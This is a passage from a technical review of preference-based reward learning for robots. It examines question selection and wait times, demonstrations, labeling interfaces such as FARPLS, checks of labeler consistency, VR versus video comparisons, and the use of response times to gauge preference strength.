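DemPref, the method in the follow-up by Bıyık and colleagues, starts with demonstrations and continues with comparisons. Fifteen people used it to teach a Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its arm low. They trained one robot with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and another with five demonstrations. They preferred the DemPref-trained robot and would rather use DemPref again, but they didn't find it significantly easier to use.

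Several participants blamed the wait. The program, which used volume removal in this study, took about 45 seconds to generate each question. One participant wrote, "I wish it was faster to generate the preference [queries]." Fifteen questions would mean about 11 minutes of waiting. Watching and answering would take only 3 minutes if people spent 12 seconds on each question, as they did on the conventional interface that Lyu and colleagues tested.

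Choosing questions carefully saves time only if the wait is short enough. The longest worthwhile wait per question is:

longest wait = seconds per answer × (questions without selection / questions with selection − 1)

| Seconds per answer | Longest wait if selection halves the questions | Longest wait if it cuts them to a third |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 12 | 12 seconds | 24 seconds |
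| 44 | 44 seconds | 88 seconds |

If selection reduces 30 questions to 15 but adds a 45-second wait to each, a session with 12-second answers grows from 6 minutes to more than 14. The adults with paralysis in the study by Shankar and colleagues needed 44 seconds per comparison, so the same wait could be acceptable for them if selection reduced the number of questions to a third.

This counts a second of waiting the same as a second of answering. Waiting takes less effort and could give people a rest, but 45 seconds is too short to do much else, and the participants clearly disliked waiting.

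Doing most of the computation beforehand can shorten the wait. For their later experiments, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 random pairs and calculated the features of every clip in advance, so the program then only had to score the pairs on the list. The drawback is that it can't ask about behaviour that isn't on the list.

Another way is to choose questions in batches. With batches of ten, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh's program took about 3 seconds per pair instead of 36 to 146. Questions in a batch are usually less informative because the program can't use the first nine answers to choose the tenth. The pairs also need to be different from each other as well as informative. If the program just took the ten pairs with the highest scores when it was most uncertain about speed, all ten might be about speed, and the answers after the first two or three would add little.

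The loss in quality is often worth accepting. If each answer takes 12 seconds, a batch question takes 15 seconds in total, while a question chosen individually takes 48 to 158. The batch provides more information per minute if its questions are, on average, at least about a third as informative as individually chosen questions that take 48 seconds, or a tenth as informative as those that take 158. Batches also let people take a proper break while the program prepares the next set.

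A program could instead prepare the next question while the person watches the current clips. It would have to prepare one question for each possible answer, which doubles the computing but could remove much of the wait.

### Why demonstrations should come first

In simulation, DemPref learned the reward as accurately from one demonstration and 10 comparisons as from 30 comparisons alone in driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with the Fetch arm.

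Bıyık and colleagues argue that the demonstration should come before the comparisons. The program chooses the comparisons, and it chooses better ones when it already has some information about the task. It has no influence over the demonstration, which provides the same information whenever the person gives it. In simulations with one demonstration and up to 15 comparisons, starting with the demonstration was consistently better, though the differences were small.

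The time saved is also fairly small. Skipping 10 to 25 comparisons at 12 seconds each saves 2 to 5 minutes, and the person needs some of that time to learn the controls and give the demonstration. The simulated demonstrations were nearly perfect because an optimizer produced them from the true reward, while many of the real participants struggled to steer the arm. Even in simulation, three demonstrations worked less well than one for the Fetch task, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of those demonstrations.

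Simulated labelers also answer the thirtieth question exactly as well as the first. If real people get worse over a session, a method that needs only 10 questions has a larger advantage than it does in simulation. But a method that stops after 10 questions may collect all its answers while the person is still learning the task, as people did early in some choice surveys.

### Telling people what to look at

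A demonstration can also mislead the program. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but ignore how close it gets to a person. The program may treat the distance from the person as intentional and then use its first few questions to correct the mistake.

*Asking Smarter Questions* tries to prevent this by sorting the features into three groups before the first comparison. The program keeps what it learned about features the person demonstrated well but discards it for features the person neglected. It assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, have almost no weight. Because most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, information gain automatically selects pairs that differ in them. Each question comes with a sentence naming the neglected feature to look at.

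In simulation, this corrected starting point improved the learned behaviour by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method. Twelve people then tried all four combinations of the standard or corrected starting point, with or without the sentence. *Asking Smarter Questions* reports that both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and that they worked best together. Their effects on workload, scored from 0 to 100, were very different:

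| Starting point | Workload without the sentence | Workload with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.7 | 17.6 |
| Corrected | 25.1 | 17.2 |

The program learned more per answer with the corrected starting point, but people found the work just as hard. With the sentence naming a feature, the program learned more per answer and people found the work easier. The sentence is also much simpler to add than a new selection method, although the program still has to identify which feature to name.

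The study tested these ideas under favourable conditions. The program received the correct sorting of the features, and the faulty demonstrations came from a simulation, so participants only answered comparisons. In practice, the program would have to work out which features a real person had neglected, and it could get this wrong.

Asking people to focus on one feature also has drawbacks. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give it over the others, and another preferred to balance the features on their own. Participants' overall rankings of the four versions didn't differ significantly. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but results then declined because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the rest. Explanations may therefore be most useful early in a session.

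Each participant answered 80 comparisons, with the order of the four versions balanced across people. This design would have been enough to check whether the sentence saved time and whether people slowed down or became less accurate, but *Asking Smarter Questions* doesn't report response times or results by position in the session.

### Creating better pairs to choose from

A program can't choose an informative pair if none of the candidate pairs are informative. Suppose a delivery robot needs to learn which surfaces a person wants it to avoid, but every route on the map crosses the same asphalt road. No pair of routes can show whether the person minds asphalt.

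*CRED* creates new pairs in two ways. It samples several very different hypotheses, works out the best route under each, and compares those routes. It also changes the simulated scene, for example by turning asphalt into grass, and searches for the version in which the best pair has the highest information gain.

In its study with 25 people, *CRED* compared this method with two others. One used random trajectories in random scenes, and the other used small variations on the best behaviour learned so far. The table shows the median results:

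| | CRED | Random trajectories and scenes | Variations on the learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended reward, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the intended reward, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7, higher is easier) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The advantage over random trajectories on the tabletop task was not statistically significant, despite the large gap between the medians.

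The random method did much better with simulated labelers than with people. On the navigation task, it was competitive with CRED in simulation but clearly worse with people. Its routes didn't have to reach the destination, which gave the program a wider range of features to compare but made the routes harder for people to interpret. A simulated labeler only adds up the features, so it can compare such routes as easily as any others.

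The extra search takes computing time, which *CRED* lists as a limitation without saying how many seconds it adds. *CRED* also doesn't report response times. Its results therefore show that people found the questions easier and taught the robot more with the same number of answers, but not that they spent less time.

### Showing people that the robot is learning

Choosing pairs only for how informative they are can also mislead people about what the robot knows. Habibian and colleagues describe a robot that has learned to stack dishes but is unsure how high to carry them. The most informative pair might show one clip in which the arm stays low and stacks the dishes, and another in which it stays high and doesn't stack them. A person who sees this pair may think the robot still hasn't learned to stack.

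The method assumes that people interpret any difference between the clips as something the robot is unsure about, and anything the clips share as something it has learned. It chooses pairs by balancing information gain against how well the pair reveals the robot's progress. In the dish example, it would show two clips that differ in height but both end with the dishes stacked.

Habibian and colleagues report that the robot learned as quickly with this method as with existing ones, and that the method also kept people informed of the robot's progress. When questions were chosen only to inform the robot, people learned no more about its progress than they did from random questions. The robot learned no better from questions chosen only to reveal its progress than from random ones.

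This could help with one complaint Lyu and colleagues heard from labelers, who wanted to know whether their answers mattered. It might keep people willing to continue, though sessions of eight questions can't show whether the effect lasts for hundreds. Occasionally showing the robot's current best attempt might work just as well, and would take only one clip.

*Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem with choosing questions by information gain alone. The clips don't get better as the robot learns, because a bad clip can be just as informative as a good one. In simulation, the average reward of the clips stayed near zero across 30 rounds of questions, so a user could teach the robot successfully without seeing any improvement.

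CMA-ES-IG builds on CMA-ES, a search method that starts with a broad range of behaviours and gradually shifts and narrows it towards those that people rank highly. With CMA-ES alone, the clips improve over time but become so similar that people struggle to tell them apart. CMA-ES-IG draws candidates from the current range, then uses information gain to choose a set of clips that differ clearly.

Dennler and colleagues had people use these methods to teach a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and a small social robot called Blossom to express happiness, sadness and anger. They report that people found CMA-ES-IG more intuitive and easier to use than the earlier approaches. But the arm's movements lasted 9 seconds each, so a person ranking four of them, as the simulated users did, would have to watch for at least 36 seconds.

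The combined method, CMA-ES-IG, didn't always learn faster than information gain alone. In simulations with 32 features, its estimates matched the true preferences much better over the session, scoring 0.52 against 0.37, where 1 is perfect. With 8 features, information gain alone was slightly ahead, at 0.85 against 0.83. The real robots used only four and six features, so the main reason to choose CMA-ES-IG for them is that people can see the robot improve.

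## Showing the clips and checking the answers

Once the program has chosen a pair of clips, the design of the screen affects how long a person takes to compare them and how often they get it wrong. Researchers can check whether the answers are reliable by asking a few extra questions. In the most detailed experiment on this with robot clips, a screen with more information made labelers slower but more consistent.

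### Clip length and playback

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips taught the program more per clip but less per frame. Very short clips save little time, so they tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length. Another project could find the best length by timing a few pairs at several lengths. Very short clips can also be hard to judge, which may be why the program never got past the first level of the Atari game Qbert when trained on human labels.

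Two 8-second clips take 8 seconds to watch side by side and 16 seconds one after the other. But a labeler looking closely at the left clip may miss a half-second collision in the right one. Playing the clips in turn avoids this, but the labeler then has to remember the first one.

de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, played the clips in turn and disabled the answer buttons until both had finished. This stops people from answering before a late collision. Their participants couldn't replay anything, however, so a missed detail was lost for good.

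Recent studies of computer-generated video, which don't involve robots, give people more control. *MultiWorldBench* (2026) has joint playback controls for both systems' videos. *Parametric Trajectory Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* (2026) plays the clips together in a loop and lets raters return to an item and change their vote, but it keeps only the latest vote. It would be better to store the earlier vote as well, because it shows which pairs people found hard. None of these studies compared different ways of playing the clips, so they don't show which works best.

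### Instructions, hints and breaks

Practice questions let people settle on their criteria before their answers count. Each labeler in *MultiWorldBench* completed 30 practice trials before 300 real ones. In *Learning User Preferences for Trajectories from Brain Signals* (2019), participants practised on five comparisons of robot movements before answering 144. Thirty practice questions at 12 seconds each take 6 minutes, which is reasonable for a paid team but excessive for a user who will answer only six real questions.

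The wording of the question matters too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used clips of a vehicle that loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. In some pairs, one clip earns more points while the other shows better decisions, so people can reasonably prefer either. If a person judges the decisions but the program treats the answer as a comparison of points, it will learn the wrong reward.

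Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers match the program's assumptions. Showing people the relevant scores and training them to judge by one rule both worked well, but showing the scores requires knowing the reward in advance. Changing only the question helped in some settings. In a follow-up, people had to apply a rule they had learned to a new task, and for one of the rules the training had no effect. The researchers suspect it was too tiring. Rewording the question takes no extra work, so designers should at least decide whether they are asking about the result or the robot's decisions.

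Some hints can bias the answers. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each clip's true reward score displayed above the video, as a tiebreaker for pairs they couldn't separate. They could also press the space bar for "equal", but the instructions discouraged it. The paper argues that the score didn't dictate people's choices, and gives an example in which most labelers preferred the clip with the lower score. But when labelers used the score to break a tie, the label came from the reward function rather than their own judgment. This hint is also unavailable when the true reward is unknown.

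Researchers also divide long sessions differently. *Learning User Preferences for Trajectories from Brain Signals* used 16 blocks of nine comparisons. Each block took about 7 minutes with pauses, so all 16 took nearly two hours. *Parametric Trajectory Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* used sessions of 20 items. Neither paper tested whether its schedule kept people more alert than another would have.

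### An experiment with 42 labelers

After the interviews that led to FARPLS, Lyu and colleagues tested it on 42 new people, randomly split into two groups of 21. Everyone labeled 105 different pairs made from the same 30 clips, plus 10 repeated pairs. Both groups saw two videos side by side and a ten-step progress bar. The bar didn't show the number of pairs, because the designers thought a large number would overwhelm people.

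One group used this plain screen and saw pairs in random order. The other used FARPLS, which adds four things:

- Buttons for key moments, such as a collision or the point where the arm picks up the can. Clicking one plays that part in a loop.
- Charts of unusual features. If one clip has an exceptionally long path, for example, a chart shows how both clips compare with the rest.
- A planned order of pairs. Labelers first see clips that differ clearly, so they learn the range of behaviour early. Later pairs depend on factors such as how similar the clips are and how much labelers disagree about them.
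- A message after each repeated pair, with praise for a matching answer or a reminder to rest.

| Average result | Plain screen | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat consistency | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Labeling time, without loading | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Mental load (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in the labels (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |
| Ease of forming criteria (1 to 7) | 4.67 | 5.62 |
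| How rewarding the work felt (1 to 7) | 3.48 | 4.71 |

The differences in consistency and labeling time are statistically significant, but those in mental load and confidence are not. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the extra information didn't affect mental load, but with groups this small, FARPLS could have raised it by more than half a point without the study detecting it.

The evidence on boredom is also weaker than it first appears. Lyu and colleagues report a significant reduction (p = 0.042), but they used a one-sided test, which can only detect a change in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

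The time per pair fell during the session in both groups, and fell faster with FARPLS. It rose slightly at the end for the FARPLS group, possibly because the last pairs were harder.

The key moments, charts, order of pairs and messages all changed together, so the study can't show which helped. The planned order may have raised the consistency score without improving anyone's judgment. The program drew each repeat from the pairs a person had already labeled, so early pairs had more chances to be repeated. If every labeled pair was equally likely each time, about 3.5 of the 10 repeats would have come from the first 15 pairs. With FARPLS, these early pairs were deliberately easy to tell apart.

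The messages could have had a similar effect. Someone who gets praise or a reminder to rest just after seeing a familiar pair may realise that the system is checking for matching answers and start trying to remember their earlier answers. A better test would add one feature at a time and give everyone the same repeated pairs.

### What the extra time bought

Labelers with FARPLS took 39% longer and made fewer inconsistent choices. Whether the extra time was worthwhile depends on how much more the program could learn from their answers. Lyu and colleagues didn't calculate this or train a reward model, so the following is a rough estimate based on their averages.

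As in the earlier estimate for the plain screen, random mistakes at a rate e would produce this consistency:

repeat consistency = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e + 2e²

Solving this for e gives the error rates below. The limit on information per answer, 1 − H(e), then follows.

| | Plain screen | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat consistency | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Estimated error rate | 12% | 6% |
| Most information per answer | 0.47 bits | 0.68 bits |
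| Time per answer | 11.7 seconds | 16.3 seconds |
| Most information per minute | 2.4 bits | 2.5 bits |

The estimated rates for the two screens are almost equal. Given how much consistency varied between people, the true rate could plausibly be 1.8 to 3.1 bits per minute for the plain screen and 1.9 to 3.2 for FARPLS.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Errors are independent and equally likely on every pair and for every person.
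- Nobody remembers an earlier answer or changes their mind for a good reason.
- People choose one of the two clips, although the system also has a value for ties.
- The program can't predict the answer in advance, so every question could provide a full bit if people made no mistakes.
- Loading takes no time.

The last assumption favours the plain screen. If every pair takes another 10 seconds to load or prepare, FARPLS provides about 1.5 bits per minute and the plain screen provides 1.3. FARPLS also provides over 40% more information per pair, which matters when each clip requires an expensive run on a physical robot. A team with plenty of clips and a fast server could use the plain screen and avoid the work of defining features and key moments.

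### How little ten repeats can show

A consistency score based on a few repeats is imprecise. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

standard error = √(c(1 − c) / n)

where c is the person's true consistency and n is the number of repeats. For a consistency of 0.79 and ten repeats, this is 0.13. If many people all had a true consistency of 0.79, about one in seven would match on six or fewer of ten repeats, and about one in eleven would match on all ten. A manager who dismissed the low scorers would mostly be punishing bad luck.

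Chance also explains much of the variation in the experiment. Scores in the plain-screen group had a standard deviation of 0.15, slightly more than the 0.13 expected if everyone were equally consistent.

Detecting fatigue that lowers consistency from 0.85 to 0.75 takes about 250 repeats in each part of the session for an 80% chance of success. Each group in the experiment had only 210 in total. Comparing the first and second half of the session with that many repeats would reliably detect only a fall of about 15 percentage points or more.

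In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how robots should behave in everyday situations, participants select suitable actions for a robot in a set of scenarios. Twenty of the scenarios appear twice, and the weight given to each person's answers equals the consistency of their selections across the repeats. This is a mild correction, because someone who selected actions by flipping a coin would match about half the time and get about half the weight of a perfectly consistent person.

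*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes looking for circular answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. This check needs no repeated questions, so it may take less time. If the person has a consistent ranking and the same probability e of error on every pair, the share of groups of three that are circular is e(1 − e), exactly half the share of repeated questions whose answers don't match.

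The 105 random pairs that each person labeled on the plain screen would contain about 56 complete groups of three. At a 12% error rate, these groups would measure one person's consistency with a standard error of about 0.10, slightly better than ten repeats and without extra questions. However, a circle usually requires a mistake on the two clips that differ most, which people rarely make, so consistency will look better than it is. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* is purely theoretical and leaves testing to future work. The check is probably more useful for comparing the start and end of a session than for estimating an error rate.

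### What repeats miss

A person can give the same wrong answer every time. In interviews after the experiment, 18 of the 21 people who used the plain screen said they hadn't noticed power usage, 14 hadn't noticed contact force and eight hadn't noticed the can's orientation. Ignoring these features wouldn't have made their answers any less consistent. The group was fairly confident in its labels, so Lyu and colleagues see the missed features as a sign of overconfidence. But power usage and contact force aren't visible in the videos, so labelers could hardly have known they were missing them.

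People may also remember their earlier answers, especially if the repeat comes soon, so a longer gap helps. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had originally found one response much better and 59% when only slightly better. This difference could be due to chance in a sample this small, but the Bradley-Terry model would predict it.

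Another option is to ask about similar items instead of identical ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored in two existing data sets. In one data set, the typical person gave clearly different scores to the two prompts in more than half of these pairs. Similar prompts are harder to recognise than exact repeats, but a small difference between them can justify a different score. Robot clips have the same problem, since two nearly identical runs may differ by one collision.

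*Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) never showed a participant the same robot clip twice. This prevents memory effects and probably reduces boredom, but it makes it impossible to measure how consistently a person answers when shown the same clip again. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, each person saw each clip about eight times.

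Three other checks cover different kinds of mistakes:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same pair | Random mistakes and changed criteria | Steady bias, and answers that people remember |
| Repeat the pair with the sides swapped | A habit of choosing the left or right clip | Features that people always overlook |
| Add an easy pair with a known answer | Guessing and lapses of attention | Mistakes on subtle differences |
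| Give several people the same pair | Unusual criteria and individual mistakes | Bias that everyone shares |

Suppose a labeler always chooses the left clip when two clips look alike, which happens in 20% of pairs, and judges the rest correctly. This person scores a perfect 1.0 on ordinary repeats, but only 0.8 when the sides are swapped. Because the bias affects only close calls, the person would still pass every easy control pair.

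Control pairs are better at catching people who guess. An attentive person who makes mistakes on 5% of easy pairs would get three or more out of ten wrong only about 1% of the time, and someone who guesses would get two or fewer wrong about 5% of the time. Control pairs only work if the clips include some obvious failures. Lyu and colleagues used only successful runs, so they couldn't have asked people to choose between a can in the bin and a can on the floor.

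In a simulator, the program can check some answers directly. *AlignDiff* (2023) compared labels about a simulated walking robot's speed and height with the true values from the physics engine. The original labelers had all received different clips, so the researchers later had to ask some of them to label the same clips to measure how well they agreed. Three labelers agreed closely on most qualities but less on how human the movement looked, which has no physical measurement.

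High agreement doesn't guarantee good labels either. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare advertisements placed in chatbot responses. After removing answers that failed quality checks, it repeatedly split the rest into random halves and found a reliability of about 0.97 between the halves. Another group of similar people would therefore probably give similar average results, but individual people may still have been unreliable, because random mistakes cancel out in an average. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that agreement checks also can't remove a bias that working conditions cause in everyone.

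All these checks take time, and discarding the answers that fail them leaves less usable data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments, or about 16%, because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other irregular behaviour. A robotics project that discarded the same share would have to collect about 830 labels to keep 700.

### Virtual reality or a flat screen

Flat videos make it harder to judge how close a robot comes or how threatening its approach feels. De Heuvel and colleagues tested whether virtual reality (VR) changes what people prefer. They had 31 people compare simulated runs of a small wheeled robot that drove past obstacles and a standing person. Participants saw the runs in a VR headset, on a screen from above, and on a screen from the standing person's viewpoint. Each person judged the same 25 pairs in all three views, for 2,325 comparisons. The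 order of the views, and of the pairs within each view, was random.

People found VR more fun and less boring than either type of video, and felt more confident in their choices. About 81% ranked it as the most useful and 91% as the one they would most like to use. They didn't rank any of the three as significantly easier to use than the others. Each session lasted about an hour, including questionnaires, so these ratings don't show whether people would still enjoy VR after several hours in a headset.

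The views agreed less than one might expect:

| Views compared | Same choice |
|---|---|
| VR and video from above | 69.2% |
| VR and video from the person's viewpoint | 68.6% |
| The two types of video | 67.0% |

De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the view, and recommend using the same view throughout a project. That is sensible, but they never repeated a pair in the same view, so we can't tell the effect of the view from ordinary inconsistency. If people made random mistakes on 19% of comparisons, their answers in two views would match about 69% of the time even if the view had no effect. Answers from the two types of video also matched each other no more often than they matched answers from VR, so these figures show no sign of an effect specific to VR.

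When people chose differently in VR and on a screen, they tended to prefer shorter, more direct routes on the screen, and the robot sometimes passed closer to the person on those routes. Random mistakes shouldn't consistently favour one kind of route, so the changes may not all be mistakes. But de Heuvel and colleagues didn't test these differences for statistical significance, because they hadn't controlled how the two routes in each pair differed.

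They also trained a separate robot policy on the 775 labels from each view and ran each one 1,000 times in simulation:

| Result | VR | From above | Person's viewpoint | No human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the person | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.25 m |
| Route length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Travel time | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s | 9.8 s |
| Runs with a collision | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |

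The VR-trained robot kept 13 centimetres further from the person than the robot trained on videos from above, without taking longer. This matches the choices people made. The differences in collisions are small enough to be chance. The differences in distance and route may also come partly from randomness in training, since the study reports results for only one policy per view. Training several policies on the same labels would show how much the policies vary.

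VR is most promising for studying how it feels to be near a robot. There is less reason to use it for judging whether an arm has placed a can in a bin, and the headset adds cost and setup time. A lab considering VR could first repeat 25 pairs in the same view to measure how often people change their answers.

### What to record and publish

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the preference data available for language models usually lack information about time on task, breaks and workload, and often don't identify which labels came from the same person. Robotics labs can avoid this easily if they set up their software before the first session. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), for example, is a labeling platform for reinforcement learning that already stores several kinds of feedback in a standard format. A useful record would include:

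- an anonymous code for each labeler, with the times of every session and break
- the clips in each pair, their left and right positions or playing order, and the position of the question in the session
- separate times for loading, watching and answering, with any replays
- every answer, including ties, "cannot judge" and votes that people later changed
- which pairs were practice questions, repeats or controls, and why any labels were discarded
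- the exact question, the instructions and a picture of the screen
- repeat consistency, control errors and response times for the early, middle and late parts of the session, with the number of answers behind each figure

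## Learning more from each answer

Most preference-learning programs learn only from which clip a person chose and ignore how long the choice took. People tend to answer faster when their preference is strong, so response time can add information beyond the choice itself. A program can also apply each label to more of the robot's data, or start from a reward model learned on earlier tasks. These methods could all reduce the number of comparisons people have to answer, but most of the published reductions come from experiments with simulated labelers.

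### How strong preferences lead to fast answers

Psychologists often explain quick choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model, which dates from 1978. It assumes that a person keeps a running total of evidence while deciding. The total starts at zero, rises with evidence for clip A, falls with evidence for clip B, and also fluctuates randomly. On average it moves at a rate m, the difference in reward between the clips. The person chooses A when the total reaches +a and B when it reaches −a. For a cautious person, a is high, so they wait for more evidence and answer more slowly but more consistently.

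Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use these formulas for the choice and the average time:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2am))

mean time = (a/m) × tanh(am)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. When the clips are equally good, m is 0 and the mean time is a². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward difference multiplied by 2a, so the two are identical when a is 0.5.

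If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the mean choice is tanh(am). Dividing it by the mean time cancels the tanh:

mean choice / mean time = m/a

Fast and consistent answers therefore indicate a strong preference. The program can't separate m from a, but if a stays the same for all of a person's answers, it can still work out the order and relative strength of that person's preferences.

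The table compares two pairs for a person with an a of 1:

| | Nearly equal clips (m = 0.2) | Clearly different clips (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing A | 60% | 98% |
| Mean choice | 0.197 | 0.964 |
| Mean time | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Mean choice / mean time | 0.2 | 2 |
| Information about m from the choice alone | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Information about m from the choice and time | 0.99 | 0.48 |

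The last two rows use weights from the analysis by Li and colleagues. A higher weight means the program can estimate m more precisely from the same number of answers. The response time adds only about 3% to the information in an answer about nearly equal clips, but it makes an answer about clearly different clips almost seven times as informative.

The reason is that choices hardly change once a preference is strong. If m rises from 2 to 3, the share of unexpected answers falls from one in 56 to one in 404, a change that would take hundreds of answers to notice. The mean time falls from 0.48 to 0.33, which takes far fewer answers to detect. This matters when a robot has to weigh one fault against another. A user may always prefer a slow run to one with a collision, but the robot also has to learn how much delay the user would accept to avoid a collision.

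Response times should therefore help least with near-ties, which active query selection tends to leave until late in a session.

### Learning from pairs that people see once

The ratio m/a comes from averages, and single answers vary a lot. Suppose a person sees the same pair three times and chooses A after 2 seconds, A after 1 second and B after 3 seconds. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the choices add up to 1 and the times to 6, so the estimate is 1/6, or about 0.17. Dividing each choice by its own time and then averaging gives 0.39, because the 1-second answer gets the most weight.

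Li and colleagues add up the choices and response times for each pair, then fit the feature weights to the ratios of choices to time. They tested this on three data sets of human choices. In one, 42 people chose between gambles with food prizes, and in another, 31 people compared 17 snacks with a reference snack ten times each. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person's data and simulated new answers from it, so the answers followed that model by design. With the same total time for questions, the program picked the person's best option more reliably when it used response times.

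Robot labelers usually see each pair only once, apart from a few repeats. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, propose a training rule that doesn't need repeats. For each answer, the program calculates:

loss = (t/2)x² − zx

Here t is the response time, z is the choice (+1 or −1), and x is the reward model's current estimate of m/a. Training minimizes the total loss, which for the three answers above is again smallest at x = 1/6. Even when every pair is different, the reward model can combine evidence across pairs that share features such as speed or distance.

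The test of the rule used real choices and response times from people who had chosen between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. The program learned from 100 choices per person and predicted 40 others with an average error rate of 6%, lower than that of a model trained on choices alone. Including response times also changed the estimates of how patient people were. The result doesn't show how many answers the response times could replace.

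A program that relies on an estimate of how long each comparison should take will learn the wrong rewards if that estimate is off. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) presents a method that reduces this problem. It first trains a rough reward model on the choices and estimates the expected time for each pair. It then trains the final reward model with a correction for the gap between the expected and actual times. Small errors in the first step have very little effect on the result.

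They prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error from using choices alone can grow exponentially as preferences get stronger, while their method's error grows much more slowly. In experiments, their method learned more accurate rewards from the same number of labels. They simulated all the choices and response times, even in a test with about 500,000 computer-generated images. Those images came from a data set of real people's preferences, but the test used a scoring program in place of the people.

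### Ranking answers by speed

People also differ in caution. In the fitted models for the food gambles, a ranged from 0.7 to 2.5. A choice between two equally good options would therefore take the least cautious person 0.5 seconds and the most cautious 6.1 seconds, not counting the time to take in the options. A program that compared their times directly would mistake the least cautious person's quick answers for strong preferences.

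*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within a group, such as one labeler's answers. It sorts each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger reward differences for the faster answers. Only the order of the times matters, so if the slowest answer in a group took 40 seconds because the phone rang, it counts the same as if it had been only just the slowest.

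Suppose a labeler answers one comparison in 9 seconds and another in 15. The reward model predicts a difference of 2 for the fast answer and 1 for the slow one, both in favour of the chosen clip. ResponseRank adds an imaginary third comparison with a difference of 0, which always comes last. It then calculates the probability of the observed order by picking one comparison at a time:

exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1) + 1) × exp(1) / (exp(1) + 1) = 0.49

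If the model had predicted 1 for the fast answer and 2 for the slow one, the probability would be only 0.22, so training favours the first version. The ordinary Bradley-Terry method would score both versions equally, because both predict the same choices with the same confidence overall. When a group has only one comparison, ResponseRank is the same as the ordinary method, so a project can mix labels with and without response times.

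Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on three kinds of simulated labelers. ResponseRank matched the ordinary method with 61% to 83% as many labels. A project that would otherwise need 700 labels would need 427 to 581, saving 24 to 55 minutes at 12 seconds per comparison. The advantage was smallest for labelers simulated with the drift-diffusion model, whose response times were the noisiest. A method that assumed an exact formula for the response times did worse than one that ignored them, because the simulated labelers worked at different speeds.

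The saving disappeared with real response times. In a data set of chatbot responses compared by 227 crowdworkers, the times were not a useful measure of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest the times were too long because the workers also had to rate the strength of their preferences, judge separate qualities and justify their choices. A robotics project that asks several questions about each pair would have the same problem unless it timed the first answer separately.

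Agreement between workers was more useful than speed. When ResponseRank ranked comparisons by how many of the four workers agreed, it matched the ordinary method on a separate benchmark with about 30% fewer pairs. This saves time only for a team that already collects several answers per pair, because collecting four answers instead of one, even for 70% as many pairs, would almost triple the work.

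Another option is to ask people how strong their preference is. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) did this with a slider for robot trajectories in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. In two user studies, the robot appeared to learn more effectively from the slider than from plain choices. In the chatbot data, ranking by whether workers called their preference "slight" or "clear" brought only a small improvement that could be due to chance. The slider may have worked better because it can record finer differences than two words, though the tasks also differed.

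### When a minority cares more

Response times may also correct a bias in labels from a team. Suppose 80% of labelers slightly prefer a robot that takes the shortest route past them (m = 0.3), and 20% strongly prefer one that keeps its distance (m = −2). With a = 1, the short route wins 52% of comparisons, but the average preference is −0.16, which favours the robot that keeps its distance. More labels can't fix this, because choices alone don't show that the minority cares much more.

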